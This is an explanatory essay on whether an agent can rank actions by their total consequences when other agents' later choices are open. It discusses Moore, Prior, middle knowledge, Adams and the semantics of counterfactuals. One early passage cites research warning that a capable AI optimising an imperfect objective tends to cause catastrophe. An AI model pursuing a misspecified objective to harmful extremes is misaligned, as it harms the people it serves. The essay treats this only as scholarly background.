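# Can an agent maximise total consequences while other agents' future choices are open?

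## What does it mean to choose an action by its total consequences?

In consequentialist ethical theories, the rightness of an action depends only on its consequences. The best known is the utilitarianism of Jeremy Bentham, John Stuart Mill and Henry Sidgwick, in which an action is right if it produces the greatest possible balance of pleasure over pain. Much work in artificial intelligence has a similar structure. The computer scientists Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig describe a rational agent as one that seeks the best outcome or the best expected outcome. *Using Agency Law to Tame AI Agents* (2025) explains that, in their view, programmers decide what counts as best when they set the agent's objective.

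An action's consequences often depend on what other people choose afterwards. If nothing has settled those choices when the agent acts, there may be no fact about what the action's outcome would be, and it becomes unclear what the agent is supposed to compare. The logician Arthur Prior raised this objection to utilitarian ethics in 1956. The difficulty arises whatever one takes to be good, and for machines as well as people.

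### Actions, outcomes and values

A consequence-based objective is a rule that ranks an agent's actions only by the value of what follows from them. It needs a set A of available actions, an outcome o(a) for each action a, and a value v(o(a)) for each outcome. The rule selects any action a in A such that v(o(a)) ≥ v(o(b)) for every other action b in A.

Almost anything can serve as v. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Consequentialism* mentions a theory on which an act is right if it increases the number of goats in Texas. The theory is absurd, but it is still consequentialist because it makes rightness depend only on consequences. A consequence-based objective gives no independent weight to anything other than consequences. An agent's past promise, for example, matters only through the effects of keeping or breaking it.

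Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, make the same distinction for AI systems. They call a reward function consequentialist if it scores outcomes regardless of how the agent produced them. A deontological objective instead scores the actions directly, as when designers train a system to imitate what people do. They worry that human preferences are too complex to write down exactly, and that a capable enough agent that optimises a fixed approximation of them will tend to cause a catastrophe. That is a problem with v, whereas other agents' choices create a problem with o that would remain even if the designer got v exactly right.

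The symbol o(a) hides a strong assumption. A function assigns exactly one thing to each of its arguments, so writing o(a) at all presupposes that every available action has one outcome. For a theory concerned with total consequences, the outcome is also very large: it is everything that would happen if the agent performed the action, to the end of history. ("Total" here refers to how far the consequences reach. Philosophers also use the word for adding up welfare across people instead of averaging it, which is a separate matter.)

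### A city, a town and a reservoir

Suppose a city must choose whether to build a reservoir or wait. A neighbouring town, which controls the upper river, will later choose whether to share its water. The best result for everyone is a reservoir that the town helps to fill. If the city builds and the town refuses, the city will have spent a great deal on a half-empty reservoir.

| | Town chooses Share | Town chooses Refuse |
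|---|---|---|
| City chooses Build | 10 | 2 |
| City chooses Wait | 6 | 4 |

Each number is the value of everything that follows, assuming for simplicity that the two choices determine the rest of history. In reality, the town's decision would be one of very many later choices. The table does not show whether the town would respond the same way to both of the city's actions. It might share if the city builds and refuse if the city waits, or the reverse.

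Build is worth 10 if the town shares and 2 if it refuses, so the table gives Build no single value until something fixes the town's choice. *Decision Problems* follows the standard practice in decision theory of treating an option as a function that assigns a value to each state of the world. Build is then the pair "10 with Share, 2 with Refuse", and Wait is the pair "6 with Share, 4 with Refuse". Build is better if the town shares and Wait is better if it refuses, but a rule that ranks actions by the value of their outcomes needs one number for each action, and that number depends on what the town chooses.

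### Moore and the actions nobody performs

The philosopher G. E. Moore set out this comparison carefully in *Ethics* (1912). He counts an action as available if the agent could have done it if he had chosen, and he postpones the question of whether the agent could really have chosen otherwise. The total effects of an action include all its effects, near and remote, direct and indirect, on every being that can feel, including the lower animals and, if they exist, God and disembodied spirits. An action is right whenever no other available action would have caused more pleasure. It is a duty only if it would cause more pleasure than every alternative, so when two actions tie for best, both are right and neither is a duty.

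Moore thought this theory partly false, and he did not believe that pleasure was the only good. But the comparison stays the same if any other value replaces pleasure. He restates the comparison in *Free Will*, a later chapter of the same book, where consequences are the best possible if they are at least as good as what "would have followed" from anything else the agent could have done.

An agent performs at most one of a set of rival actions. The others never happen, so they have no actual effects. But we cannot use the rule to judge even the action the agent performed unless there is an outcome that each of the others would have had.

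In the reservoir case, if the city builds and the town shares, the result is worth 10. Waiting would have produced 6 or 4, so building was right whatever the town would have done had the city waited. If the city builds and the town refuses, the result is worth only 2, so building was wrong, again whatever the town would have done. But if the city waits and the town shares, for a value of 6, whether waiting was right depends on what the town would have done had the city built. Waiting was a mistake if the town would have shared (10) and right if it would have refused (2). The same uncertainty arises if the city waits and the town refuses, for a value of 4. A historian with a perfect record of every event could not settle the matter from that record alone. She would also need to know what the town would have done if the city had built the reservoir, and it is disputed whether anything in the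 record or the laws of nature fixes that.

Moore knew that his standard was hard to apply. In *Ethics in Relation to Conduct*, a chapter of his earlier *Principia Ethica* (1903), he lists what one would have to know to show that an action is a duty: the other conditions that will combine with it to determine its effects, everything that it will affect "throughout an infinite future", the value of all this, and the same facts about every alternative. He concludes that we can never be sure of having found our duty, and adds that no sensible person relies on a forecast beyond a few centuries. But he suggests that the differences between the effects of our actions may fade with time, because the further ahead one looks, the more events depend on circumstances that are the same whichever action one takes.

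In Moore's view, a right answer exists and we lack only the causal knowledge to reach it. The town's decision fits this view badly. It is one of the "other conditions", but it may differ depending on what the city does, since the town may be responding to the city's action. And if the decision is still open, there is not yet a fact about it for the city to know.

### What it takes for a future to be unsettled

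Determinism is the thesis that, given the way things are at one time, the laws of nature fix everything that happens afterwards. It is different from predictability, though people often confuse the two. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Determinism* explains that a deterministic world can be far too complicated for anyone inside it to predict, and that parts of a non-deterministic world can be quite regular.

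Indeterminism is the denial of determinism, which is a weak claim on its own. The same entry describes a world in which particles spring into existence without a cause, but only once in a thousand years within a region a thousand light-years in radius. Determinism is false in that world, yet the result of nearly every human decision could still be fixed long in advance. So anyone who thinks the town's choice is unsettled has to make a claim about that choice in particular, because it doesn't follow from indeterminism in general. "Open" also doesn't mean the same as "free", since compatibilists hold that a person can choose freely even if earlier events determine the choice. Here, an open choice is a later choice by another agent that nothing has settled when the first agent acts.

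Logicians represent such choices with a tree. Saul Kripke sketched the idea in a letter to Prior in 1958, and Prior developed it in the following decade, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Branching Time* (2025) recounts. Each point of the tree is a moment, which is a momentary state of the whole world. A history is one complete possible course of events. Histories share a past, divide towards the future and never rejoin. Just before the city decides, four kinds of history run through the present, one for each cell of the table. Once the city builds, only the Build/Share and Build/Refuse histories remain possible.

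A counterfactual states what would happen, or would have happened, if something were the case, such as "if the city had waited, the town would have shared". The tree contains some histories in which the city waits and the town shares, and others in which the city waits and the town refuses. This makes it true that the town might have shared. But Moore's comparison requires a fact about which kind of history *would* have come about, and the tree doesn't supply one.

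Ethicists mostly assume that this further fact exists. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* (2019), contributors to one long-running debate all write as if there were facts about how an agent would act, not just how they might act, in any situation. The entry attributes this to ease of exposition and calls the assumption "counterfactual determinism". (That debate concerns an agent's own later choices, and the different question of whether someone ought to make a commitment that they could keep but would freely fail to keep.) In the city's case, the assumption is a serious problem because it takes for granted the fact that seems to be missing.

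### Chance, credence and expected value

Two kinds of probability are easily confused. A chance is an objective probability, which doesn't depend on anyone's opinion. A credence is an agent's degree of belief, expressed as a probability. Suppose the town has already held a binding vote on whether to share, and the city hasn't heard the result. The chance that the town shares is now either 1 or 0, but the city may reasonably have a credence of one half that it will.

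The expected value of an action is the average of the values it might lead to, weighted by their probabilities. *Decision Theory* gives the corresponding method for utility, which is to multiply the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and add the results. If the probability of Share is one half after either action, Build has an expected value of 6 and Wait has an expected value of 5. The 6 is an average of two possible histories, worth 10 and 2. No possible history gives Build the value 6, so it is not the value of an outcome in Moore's sense.

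In Marklund and colleagues' model, each policy, meaning a plan for how to act, has a probability distribution over outcomes, and the agent picks the policy with the highest average reward. So the agent needs a probability for everything in an outcome, including other people's decisions, but it never needs the single outcome o(a). In one of their examples, a coding agent runs a company's software, and an outcome is a whole sequence of future observations, including the prompts that users will write.

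### Why the town's choice may be unsettled

When the city's planners complain that they cannot tell what the town will do, they could be describing any of three situations, and it matters greatly which one.

Perhaps nothing yet determines the council's choice, and only in this case is the choice open. The council will debate next year, and the present state of the world and the laws of nature are compatible with either vote. Better information would not help the planners, because there is no hidden result to discover. Some philosophers believe that there is still a truth about what the council would freely decide. Without such a truth, Build has the value 10 on some branches and 2 on others, but no single value.

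Alternatively, something does determine the choice, but the planners do not know what it is. The locked drawer is the obvious case, but if determinism is true, every future vote is like this, including votes by people not yet born. Build then has a definite value, either 10 or 2, and the planners do not know which. Moore described this predicament. In the case of the locked drawer, the planners might be able to find out by telephoning the clerk.

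In the remaining case, the town's choice depends on what it expects the city to do. Suppose the planners begin their forecast in autumn, the town sets its budget in January, and the city decides in March. The town will pay for a connecting pipe only if it expects the city to build, and it will share if the pipe is in place and refuse otherwise. If the planners forecast Share, the city's best action is Build, so the town expects the city to build, pays for the pipe, and shares. If they forecast Refuse, the city's best action is Wait, so the town expects the city to wait, doesn't pay for the pipe, and refuses. Either forecast comes true, but the first leads to a result worth 10 and the second to a result worth 4.

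This can be true even if the world is fully deterministic. A complete description of the world in autumn would then determine the town's answer, but partly by determining what the planners are about to forecast. The planners cannot first look up the value of Build and then reason from it, because the town's answer depends partly on their reasoning.

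## Why did Arthur Prior deny that actions have total consequences?

Arthur Prior (1914–1969) was the New Zealand logician who invented tense logic, which treats "it was the case that" and "it will be the case that" as logical operators, like "not". He published his paper "The Consequences of Actions" in 1956 as his half of a symposium with the moral philosopher D. D. Raphael, and reprinted it in his collection *Papers on Time and Tense* (1968).

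Stephen Boulter, in *Can Consequences Be Right-Makers?*, quotes the central passage. Prior grants that an agent may have several alternative actions to choose from. But he denies that any of them has "total consequences", or would bring about a definite state of the world that is better than what the other choices would bring about. His reason is that other agents are presumably free too, so the total future depends on what they choose as well. The argument can be set out like this:

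1. Determinism is false, and some human choices are free in the sense that nothing settles them in advance.
2. The agent who is now deciding is not the only one with such choices. Other people will make them later.
3. The total future state of the world depends on what those people choose as well as on what the agent chooses.
4. Until they choose, there is no fact about what they would freely choose if the agent performed a given action.
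5. So no available action has a definite total state of the world as its outcome.

Prior doesn't state the fourth premise in the passage, but the conclusion doesn't follow without it. If he is right, there are no total consequences to compare under Moore's rule. On the most charitable version of the rule, which Alan Hájek gives in *Consequentialism, Cluelessness, Clumsiness, and Counterfactuals*, a right action is one that would have the best consequences if it were performed. In Prior's view, there is no single set of consequences that the action would have.

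### A total that nobody can calculate, and a total that does not exist

Prior agrees that other people's choices upset one's calculations, but his objection is that an action's total consequences do not exist: "the point is rather that there is no such totality". He expected readers to mistake this for the complaint that the future is hard to predict.

Planners with a complete description of the present and unlimited computing power could work out what Build is worth if the town has already voted and locked the result in a drawer. If the vote is still open, their calculation would leave two kinds of possible history, one for each result, even if they made no error and left nothing out. Moore's hope that the effects of our actions fade with time doesn't help them, because the town votes next year.

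*Essays On Logic*, a review of the 1968 collection in the Christchurch newspaper *The Press*, gives a rather different impression of the paper. It describes Prior using the nursery rhyme in which a kingdom falls for want of a horseshoe nail to ask how far we should blame the blacksmith's incompetent assistant for the loss. According to the reviewer, Prior answers that we can say what the assistant's duty was, if he had any, but can't reasonably hold him responsible for the total consequences, because nobody could expect him to foresee them all. The reviewer adds that this holds whether or not we are determinists.

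That point is about foresight, and it can't be all Prior meant, because he says explicitly that the trouble goes deeper than calculation. The paper most likely makes two claims. The first is about blame and depends only on people's ignorance of the remote future. The second is about whether there is a total at all and depends on other agents' choices being open, so a determinist can accept the first claim and reject the second.

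In the passage, Prior denies that actions have total consequences because other agents are free. Boulter is more cautious than he needs to be when he says it is "just possible" that Prior was making a point about what exists. He connects this reading with Prior's presentism, the view that only present things exist. But presentism would make the future equally unreal in a fully determined world, and Prior's argument wouldn't apply there, because exactly one outcome would still follow from each action.

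### The missing premise

Prior's argument needs the fourth premise. Suppose the town's choice is free and undetermined, but the town would freely share if the city built and would freely refuse if the city waited. Then Build is worth 10 and Wait is worth 4. Each action has a single outcome, even though determinism is false, the town is free, and the future depends on its choice. Prior's three explicit premises are true in this case and his conclusion is false, so he has to deny that there are any truths about what the town would freely do if the city built or waited.

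His later work in tense logic shows how he could defend that denial. He came to hold that a choice can't be open if there is already a truth about how it will go, and *A. N. Prior's journey to 'real' freedom* sets out the formal argument. Here F(m)p means "m years from now, it will be the case that p", P(n)p means "n years ago, it was the case that p", and Lp means "it is necessary that p", which covers anything nobody can now prevent. Suppose p is "the town shares" and F(1)p is true, so the town will share in a year.

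1. If the town will share in a year, then a year ago it was true that the town would share two years later. In symbols, P(1)F(2)p.
2. Nobody can now change what has already been the case, so LP(1)F(2)p.
3. It is also a necessary truth that if P(1)F(2)p, then F(1)p.
4. Whatever follows necessarily from something necessary is itself necessary. So LF(1)p, and the town can no longer refuse.

The same steps show that if the town will refuse, it can no longer share. So if one of the two forecasts must be true now, the choice isn't open.

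Prior worked out two ways of resisting this argument, most fully in *Past, Present and Future* (1967). In the system he preferred, which he named after Charles Sanders Peirce, "the town will share" is true now only if the town shares on every history that runs through the present moment. While the choice is open, the town shares on some histories and refuses on others, so neither forecast is true and the argument lacks the true forecast it needs as a premise. In the system he named after the medieval philosopher William of Ockham, a statement about the future is true or false only relative to a history. "The town will share" is true relative to a history on which the town shares, but it isn't necessary, because the town refuses on other histories.

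Neither system gives the planners what they want. Under the Peircean rule, there is no truth yet about what the town will do. Under the Ockhamist rule, Build is worth 10 relative to one history and 2 relative to another, as the table already showed. These systems came a decade after the 1956 paper, so they are evidence of how Prior would have filled the gap but not part of the original argument.

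The argument above concerns what *will* happen, but Moore's comparison requires facts about what *would* happen after each action. Suppose it is true today that if the city built, the town would freely share, and suppose the city then builds. It ought to follow that the town will share, but according to Prior that isn't true until the town has decided. Anyone who accepts his view of open futures therefore has good reason to reject the counterfactual as well. Someone who thinks there are truths about future free choices can resist the earlier argument by denying that a past truth about a later choice is beyond everyone's control in the way that a past flood is.

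### From predestination to real freedom

In the passage, Prior assumed, without argument, that people are free. This is surprising, since he had been a determinist for much of his life. He grew up in a Methodist family that believed firmly in free will. At sixteen, after reading Einstein and the eighteenth-century Calvinist theologian Jonathan Edwards, he wrote that human free will was "logically meaningless". He later followed the theologian Karl Barth and for years accepted some form of predestination, the doctrine that God has decided in advance who will be saved.

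Hasle and Jakobsen, in *Prior's turn from determinism to indeterminism*, date Prior's move away from determinism mostly to between 1949 and 1953. They found clear and persuasive defences of determinism among his early writings, but no paper or note explaining why he gave it up. They conclude that he came to treat free will as a basic fact. *A. N. Prior's journey to 'real' freedom* dates his sympathy for free will earlier. In a 1942 paper, written while he had lost his faith, Prior described a "loosely packed" universe of the kind William James had believed in, where people have room to act freely but are close enough to affect one another. He thought the universe seemed to be like this. Three years later he told his wife Mary that the philosopher Pierre Bayle's arguments against free will were so bad that they had strengthened his belief in it, which had never been very strong.

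The 1942 paper also contains something close to the later argument. Prior considers Father Zosima in *The Brothers Karamazov*, who believes that each person is responsible for all. He replies that you could have total responsibility only if you had free will and nobody else did. In 1956 he makes a similar claim about consequences, that an action has no definite total if even one other person's choices are free.

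Whether Build has a definite total may depend on what Prior meant by "free". When he was a determinist, he had described a sportsman in the heat of a game, who acts on his own wishes without obstruction, and had allowed that this might be all that real freedom amounts to. If the town is free only in this sense, which is close to compatibilism, its choice may already be settled, and Build may have a definite total. But Hasle and Jakobsen show that Prior had abandoned this idea by the time of a 1957 discussion with the philosopher J. L. Mackie. Mackie asked him to imagine that a Mr Smith had secretly predicted all his decisions over a long period and had always been right. Asked whether this would incline him to withdraw the claim that he had been making decisions, Prior said "Yes". So for Prior, a real decision was one that nobody could have reliably predicted.

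Since Prior never gave his reasons, the argument can't persuade a determinist. It shows only that if other people's choices are open in Prior's sense, and there are no truths about what they would choose, then Moore's theory has no totals to compare. This is still a serious result, because many people who deliberate about what to do believe that others could really choose either way.

The conclusion may not depend on free will. In a 1962 paper, Prior compares free choices to electrons' jumps between orbits, which may have no cause. If an uncaused jump in a Geiger counter could decide whether a hospital's alarm goes off, then an action that brings someone into the hospital has no single total outcome either. According to PhilPapers' summary of *objective and subjective consequentialism*, if indeterminism is true, there may be no determinate fact about what an act's outcome would be, only a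 probability distribution over possible outcomes. Other agents make the problem more pressing because their choices are so common and because they respond to what we do. For example, the nail in the rhyme matters only because a rider relied on the horse and a king relied on the rider.

### Prior and middle knowledge

The best-known alternative to Prior's missing premise is the theory of middle knowledge, which the Jesuit Luis de Molina developed in the sixteenth century. According to Molina, God knew, before deciding what to create, what every possible person would freely do in every possible situation. God could know this only if there were truths about what people would freely do, and Prior has to deny that there are.

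Prior had rejected Molina's theory long before 1956. In a text of 1942 he complained that it offers freedom only from God's direct planning, together with "complete slavery to an impersonal system of necessary connections". *A. N. Prior's journey to 'real' freedom* points out that this misdescribes Molina. Prior took the theory to be about what people are bound to do in given circumstances, but Molina held that these truths are contingent, because the person does one thing and could have done the other. So Prior's complaint about slavery begs the question against Molina.

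Prior asked a better question in a letter to Mary in April 1945. Molina's God has to work with conditions that he didn't lay down, so who did? Prior found the lack of an answer "sinister". His worry has a secular counterpart. Suppose it is true that the town would share if the city built. What makes it true? The laws of nature and the town's present character don't, since both are compatible with refusal. The town hasn't decided, and if the city waits, the town will never face that decision. This gives some support to Prior's missing premise, though a follower of Molina can reply that some truths need nothing further to make them true.

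### Boulter's more radical objection

Boulter thinks that consequentialism has a problem even if the future is completely settled. When an agent acts, most of the consequences haven't happened yet. In his view they therefore don't exist, and what doesn't exist can't make anything right. He presents this as six propositions that can't all be true:

1. Human actions can have moral properties, such as being right or wrong.
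2. If an action is right or wrong, some property of the action makes it so. The property may be intrinsic, or it may be a relation to something else.
3. Only consequences make actions right or wrong.
4. A real relation requires the things that it relates to exist at the same time.
5. An action that someone performs is right or wrong at the time of its performance.
6. The consequences that make it right or wrong do not all exist while the agent is performing it.

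Suppose the city builds, and building is right. The fifth proposition implies that building is right at the time the city builds. The third implies that its consequences make it right, and the fourth implies that those consequences must exist while the city is building. But the water arrives years later. Boulter concludes that the consequentialist should give up the third proposition, which is consequentialism itself.

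Boulter's objection, unlike Prior's, still applies if the town's vote is in the locked drawer or the whole world is deterministic. In either case Build has one definite outcome, which is enough for Prior, but Boulter objects because that outcome hasn't happened yet.

Boulter considers several replies consequentialists might make. They might say that an action's *expected* consequences make it right, but expectations are states of the agent's mind and come before the action, so they aren't consequences of it. They might appeal to an action's power to produce good results, but Boulter thinks such a power belongs to the action itself, so this reply gives up the idea that actions are neutral apart from what they lead to. They might say that a past action becomes right as its effects come in, but then a war that has already ended could be wrong this year, right in two years and wrong again later.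 If they wait for the last effect before judging the action, the verdict comes too late for anyone to use.

Boulter also considers eternalism, the view that past, present and future events are equally real. This would supply the missing consequences, but he fears that it leads to fatalism and makes deliberation pointless, because the agent would "already" be performing the action. That objection looks weak, because an eternalist believes that next March is real in something like the way that a distant place is real, not that it is happening now. If the city builds in March because its planners deliberated in February, their deliberation made a difference. Eternalism has a limitation that Boulter doesn't press, which is that it adds only the events that actually happen. If the city builds, the eternalist's future contains the results of building but not what would have followed from waiting,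 which Moore's comparison also requires.

He also discusses the suggestion that an action affects which possibilities remain open, and is right if it leaves the best of them open. This rule favours Build in the reservoir case, since only building keeps the history worth 10 available, but it would do so even if the town were almost certain to refuse. Boulter himself objects that merely possible worlds have no causal connection with the people an action affects, and that possibilities rooted in the natures of actual things lead back to the natural law theories of Aristotle and Aquinas.

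### Can something later make an action right?

Boulter's fourth and fifth propositions would also rule out ordinary claims that we accept. Suppose a forecaster says on Monday that it will rain on Tuesday, and it does. We ordinarily say that her forecast was true when she made it, although the rain that made it true came later. Or suppose a man swallows poison on Monday and dies of it on Friday. The dose was fatal when he took it, and we can say so without supposing that it changed on Friday, after his body had absorbed it and it had ceased to exist.

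If a real relation requires both things to exist at once, then either these descriptions are mistaken or being true and being fatal are not real relations in Boulter's sense. The first option is hard to believe. The second lets the consequentialist say that being right isn't a real relation in that sense either. Boulter could answer that being right is more substantial than being true or being fatal, because it gives people reasons to act. But when Moore calls an action right, he means only that its consequences compare well with those the alternatives would have had, so he doesn't need a property that is complete by the time the agent has finished acting.

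Part of the trouble is that the fifth proposition is ambiguous. It might mean that an action performed on Monday is correctly described as right on Monday, or that everything that makes it right is already present on Monday. Boulter's argument needs the second meaning, but ordinary moral thinking supports only the first. Holly Smith, in *Dated Rightness and Moral Imperfection*, separates the relevant dates by recommending statements of the form "S ought, at one time, to perform an act at that time or later". For example, someone may have an obligation on Tuesday night to give students a list on Wednesday, but no longer have that obligation on Wednesday. This example doesn't show that later events can make an action right, but it does show that a moral judgment about an action can hold at a different time from the action itself. Boulter's talk of an action's being right "at the time it is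 performed" doesn't distinguish the two times.

The comparison with predictions answers Boulter well as long as the future is settled. It helps much less against Prior, who would say that a prediction about an open choice is not yet true when someone makes it. In a passage that *A. N. Prior's journey to 'real' freedom* quotes, he accepts as a law of logic that whatever is now the case will always have been the case. But he denies that whatever is now the case was always *going* to be the case, because he thinks that nothing a free agent brings about was going to happen before the agent decided on it. If the planners announce in March that the town will share, and the town later shares, their announcement has come true, but in Prior's view it wasn't true in March. Likewise, it could not be true that building was right until the town had made its choice.

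Even waiting to see what happens can't complete Moore's comparison, because his rule requires a result whether the city builds or waits. Suppose one planner bets another that the town will share if the city builds. The town's vote will decide who wins if the city builds, but if the city waits, the bet is off and neither planner ever wins.

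## Is there a fact about what another person would freely choose?

In the First Book of Samuel, David rescues the town of Keilah from the Philistines and settles his men there. He then hears that King Saul plans to besiege the town to capture him. David consults an ephod, a divination instrument that apparently gave yes-or-no answers, and asks God whether Saul will come and whether the people of Keilah will hand him over. God answers yes both times. David leaves and hides in the hills, so Saul never besieges Keilah and its people never have to choose whether to betray David.

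God's answers make better sense as counterfactuals than as predictions, which would have been false because there was no siege and no betrayal. If David stayed, Saul would besiege the town, and if Saul besieged it, the people would surrender David. Since everyone involved would have been acting freely, these are counterfactuals of freedom, statements about what someone would freely choose in given circumstances. The planners' bet was also about a counterfactual of freedom.

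The Jesuits often cited the story of Keilah in a dispute with the Dominicans that began in the 1580s. The Dominicans seemed to believe that God controls history by causing people's actions. Molina and his fellow Jesuit Francisco Suárez held that God instead arranges circumstances in which he knows people will freely do what he wants. They called this knowledge "middle" because it lies between God's knowledge of what is merely possible and his knowledge of what is actual. The philosopher Robert Adams revived the dispute in *Middle Knowledge* (1973), saying he could not understand what it would be for counterfactuals about what people would freely do to be true. He developed the objection in *Middle Knowledge and the Problem of Evil* (1977).

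### What could make the answer true?

Adams considers what could make it true that Saul would have attacked Keilah if David had stayed. A prediction can be true because the event later happens, but the siege of Keilah never happened. Saul's attack doesn't follow logically from David's staying. David's presence and the rest of the situation might have caused Saul to attack, but then Saul would not have been free in the Jesuits' sense, which excludes causal determination.

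Saul's intentions and character are more promising. He intended to besiege David, and the leading men of Keilah may have been cowardly and ungrateful. But free people sometimes act out of character or abandon their plans. So Adams accepts only that Saul would *probably* have besieged the town and that its people would *probably* have surrendered David. David could prudently act on these probabilities, but they aren't enough for Moore's comparison, because an action that would probably have had one result might still have had another.

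Suárez's answer was that "Saul would probably attack" can only mean "it is probably true that Saul would attack", which nobody can consistently say while denying that "Saul would attack" could be true. Adams takes the sentence to mean that if David had stayed, there would definitely have been facts about Saul's plans and temperament that made an attack probable. In the same way, "the town would probably share" can describe the council's leanings without implying that there is a fact about how it would vote.

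Adams found another case more troubling. Most of us are sure that a butcher with meat to sell would have sold us a pound of ground beef if we had asked, and we also suppose he would have been free to refuse. Adams thinks that either there was a minute chance of refusal, which we normally ignore, or the butcher's character would have caused him to sell. Adams isn't altogether happy with either option, but he rejects a third, that the butcher's character made the sale certain without causing it, because he can't see what such certainty would consist in. A minute chance of refusal hardly matters when we are buying beef, but total consequences include every later choice that anyone makes, and over millions of choices some surprises are almost inevitable.

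Adams does accept some statements about what free people would have done. In an example from the philosopher Alvin Plantinga, a mayor named Curley Smith takes a bribe of $35,000 to drop his opposition to a freeway. Plantinga claims that Smith would also have accepted $36,000. Adams agrees, because Smith did accept the smaller bribe and a larger offer would not have made him less likely to accept.

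Adams's reasoning would sometimes help a historian apply Moore's rule. Suppose the city waits and the town shares, and building would not have made the town any less likely to share. By that reasoning, the town would still have shared if the city had built, so waiting produced 6 when building would have produced 10. But this is true partly because of how the town actually voted, so the planners could not have relied on it before the vote. The reasoning also doesn't help if building would have made the town less likely to share.

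### Basic facts about what people would do

Molina and Suárez thought that counterfactuals of freedom could be true even though nothing causes the choice. Molina held that God's mind was so perfect that God could know with certainty what was in itself uncertain. Suárez saw that this doesn't help, because understanding something completely already includes everything there is to understand about it. If there is no truth about what someone would do, even God can't know it.

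Suárez proposed instead that every possible person has a property corresponding to each free choice they might face. The town, for example, would have either the property that it would share if the city built or the property that it would refuse. On this view, nothing else about the town, or about anything outside it, explains which of these properties it has. Adams says he has no conception of such a property, but concedes that it is very hard to refute someone who claims to have that conception.

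Stefánsson (2017), in *Counterfactual Skepticism and Multidimensional Semantics*, defends basic facts of this kind without appealing to God. He calls them "counterfacts" and argues that we need them to preserve ordinary beliefs that have nothing to do with free will. Suppose his partner is putting away a plate, and he tells her that if she had dropped it, it would have fallen to the floor. On a common interpretation of quantum mechanics, there is a tiny chance that the plate would have flown off sideways instead. So it might not have fallen, which seems to make his remark false. The same reasoning would make almost every ordinary counterfactual false.

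Ignoring such tiny chances would create another problem. The chance that the middle of the plate would first touch any particular point on the floor is also tiny, so if we ignored all of those chances, we would have to say of every point that the plate would not have landed there. Stefánsson prefers to say that there is a basic fact about where it would have landed, although we can't observe it. He admits that many people will find this hard to believe, but he thinks every way out of the problem has some counterintuitive result.

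If there are basic facts like these, Moore's comparison has everything it needs. A response pattern is a full specification of what another agent would do after each action open to the first agent. The town has four possible response patterns:

| The town would | Value of Build | Value of Wait |
|---|---|---|
| share whatever the city did | 10 | 6 |
| share only if the city built | 10 | 4 |
| share only if the city waited | 2 | 6 |
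| refuse whatever the city did | 2 | 4 |

On this view exactly one row is true of the town, even though its choice is open. Building is right if the town would share after the city built, and otherwise waiting is right. The planners could study the council's character and the laws of nature for ever without discovering which row is true, but Moore did not claim that we could discover our duty.

### Why predictions seem better off

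Many philosophers object that facts about what a person would freely choose have no ground, meaning that nothing about what exists, or what it is like, accounts for them. Defenders of middle knowledge reply that ordinary predictions have the same problem. Suppose someone correctly predicts that a fair coin will land heads. Many of us would say the prediction was already true before the toss, although nothing had yet settled how the coin would land. If a prediction can be true without a present ground, perhaps a counterfactual about a free choice can be too.

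Hájek explains why this comparison is attractive. We can imagine possible histories as a tree, with a thin red line marking the branch that history will actually follow. A believer in counterfacts adds another red line for each thing that might have happened but didn't. The comparison also fits the grammar, since "would" is the past tense of "will".

But he thinks that the comparison fails, because most predictions have a "moment of reckoning". We toss the coin and look at it, and a perfectly ordinary event makes the prediction true or false. If nobody ever tosses the coin, no event can do the same for "it would have landed heads". There are predictions that never reach a moment of reckoning, such as "nobody will ever build a city here", but ordinary facts about what happens at that place still make them true. Counterfacts are also far more numerous. The actual future needs only one red line,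 while counterfacts require a complete history for every possible starting point. Hunt (1990), in *Middle knowledge*, likewise argues that knowledge of the future and middle knowledge differ too much for the first to vindicate the second. (Prior would not have accepted even the prediction about the coin.)

This seems to count against accepting basic facts, but it doesn't show that they are impossible. In *A defense of middle knowledge*, Otte (1987) points out that Adams had not demonstrated that counterfactuals of freedom must be false, and grants that he himself had not demonstrated that they could be true. Adams later argued, in *An anti-Molinist argument* (1991), that if God consults these truths before deciding whom to create, they come before the person's existence and choices in the order of explanation. He argues that a choice that comes after such a truth in that order isn't free.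 Craig, in *Robert Adams's New Anti-Molinist Argument*, objects that Adams may be using "explanatory priority" in more than one sense.

In *No fact of the middle*, Khoo (2022) argues, without relying on theology, that there are no counterfacts, meaning facts about what would have happened that no other facts entail. If there were, we could not know them, so we would often be unable to tell whether it was fitting to regret what we had done. But in some of these cases we clearly can tell. A believer in counterfacts could reply that whether regret is fitting depends on what we had reason to expect, not on what would really have happened. We could then judge whether regret was fitting without knowing the counterfacts, but they would matter less to how we judge our actions.

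### The most similar possible world

The standard theory of counterfactuals, from the philosophers Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis, uses possible worlds, which are complete ways that things could be. Roughly, as Hájek summarises it in *Similarity accounts of counterfactuals*, a counterfactual is true exactly when its "would" part holds in the worlds most like ours where its "if" part holds. To find out whether a match would have lit if struck, we check whether it lights in the worlds where someone strikes it and everything else is as much like our world as possible.

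Suppose the city waits. In some of the most similar worlds where it builds, the town shares, and in others it refuses. Lewis requires all of the most similar worlds to agree, so he would count both "the town would have shared" and "the town would have refused" as false. Stalnaker believes that there is always exactly one most similar world, but that it may be indeterminate which one it is. He deals with this by a method called supervaluation:

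1. Consider every acceptable way of choosing one world as the most similar.
2. A statement is true if it comes out true on all of these choices, and false if it comes out false on all of them.
3. If it comes out true on some choices and false on others, it is indeterminate.

So for Stalnaker it is indeterminate whether the town would have shared. But it is true that either it would have shared or it would have refused, because one of these is true whichever world we choose. This is an instance of conditional excluded middle, the principle that for any A and C, either C would be true if A were, or C would be false if A were.

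Suárez relied on the same principle to argue that one of each pair of opposite claims about Saul must be true. Adams rejects the principle, and credits Suárez's Dominican opponent Diego Alvarez with seeing the mistake. One can deny that the town would have shared without saying that it would have refused, because it might have done either.

Lewis was uneasy about denying the principle. He discussed the French composer Bizet and the Italian composer Verdi. On his theory, it is false that if they had been compatriots they would both have been French, and also false that if they had been compatriots they would not both have been French. He admitted this sounds like a contradiction. Stefánsson thinks one of the two must be true. He adds that our degrees of confidence seem to support the principle. We would be about half confident that an untossed coin would have landed heads and about half confident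 that it would have landed tails, which is odd if both claims are certainly false.

These intuitions are weaker evidence than they seem. Even Lewis can accept that if someone had tossed the coin, it would have landed heads or tails, because it does so in all of the most similar worlds where it is tossed. It doesn't follow that it lands on the same side in all of them. Being half confident that it would have landed heads may only reflect the chance of heads given a toss, just as Adams took "Saul would probably attack" to be about how likely an attack would have been.

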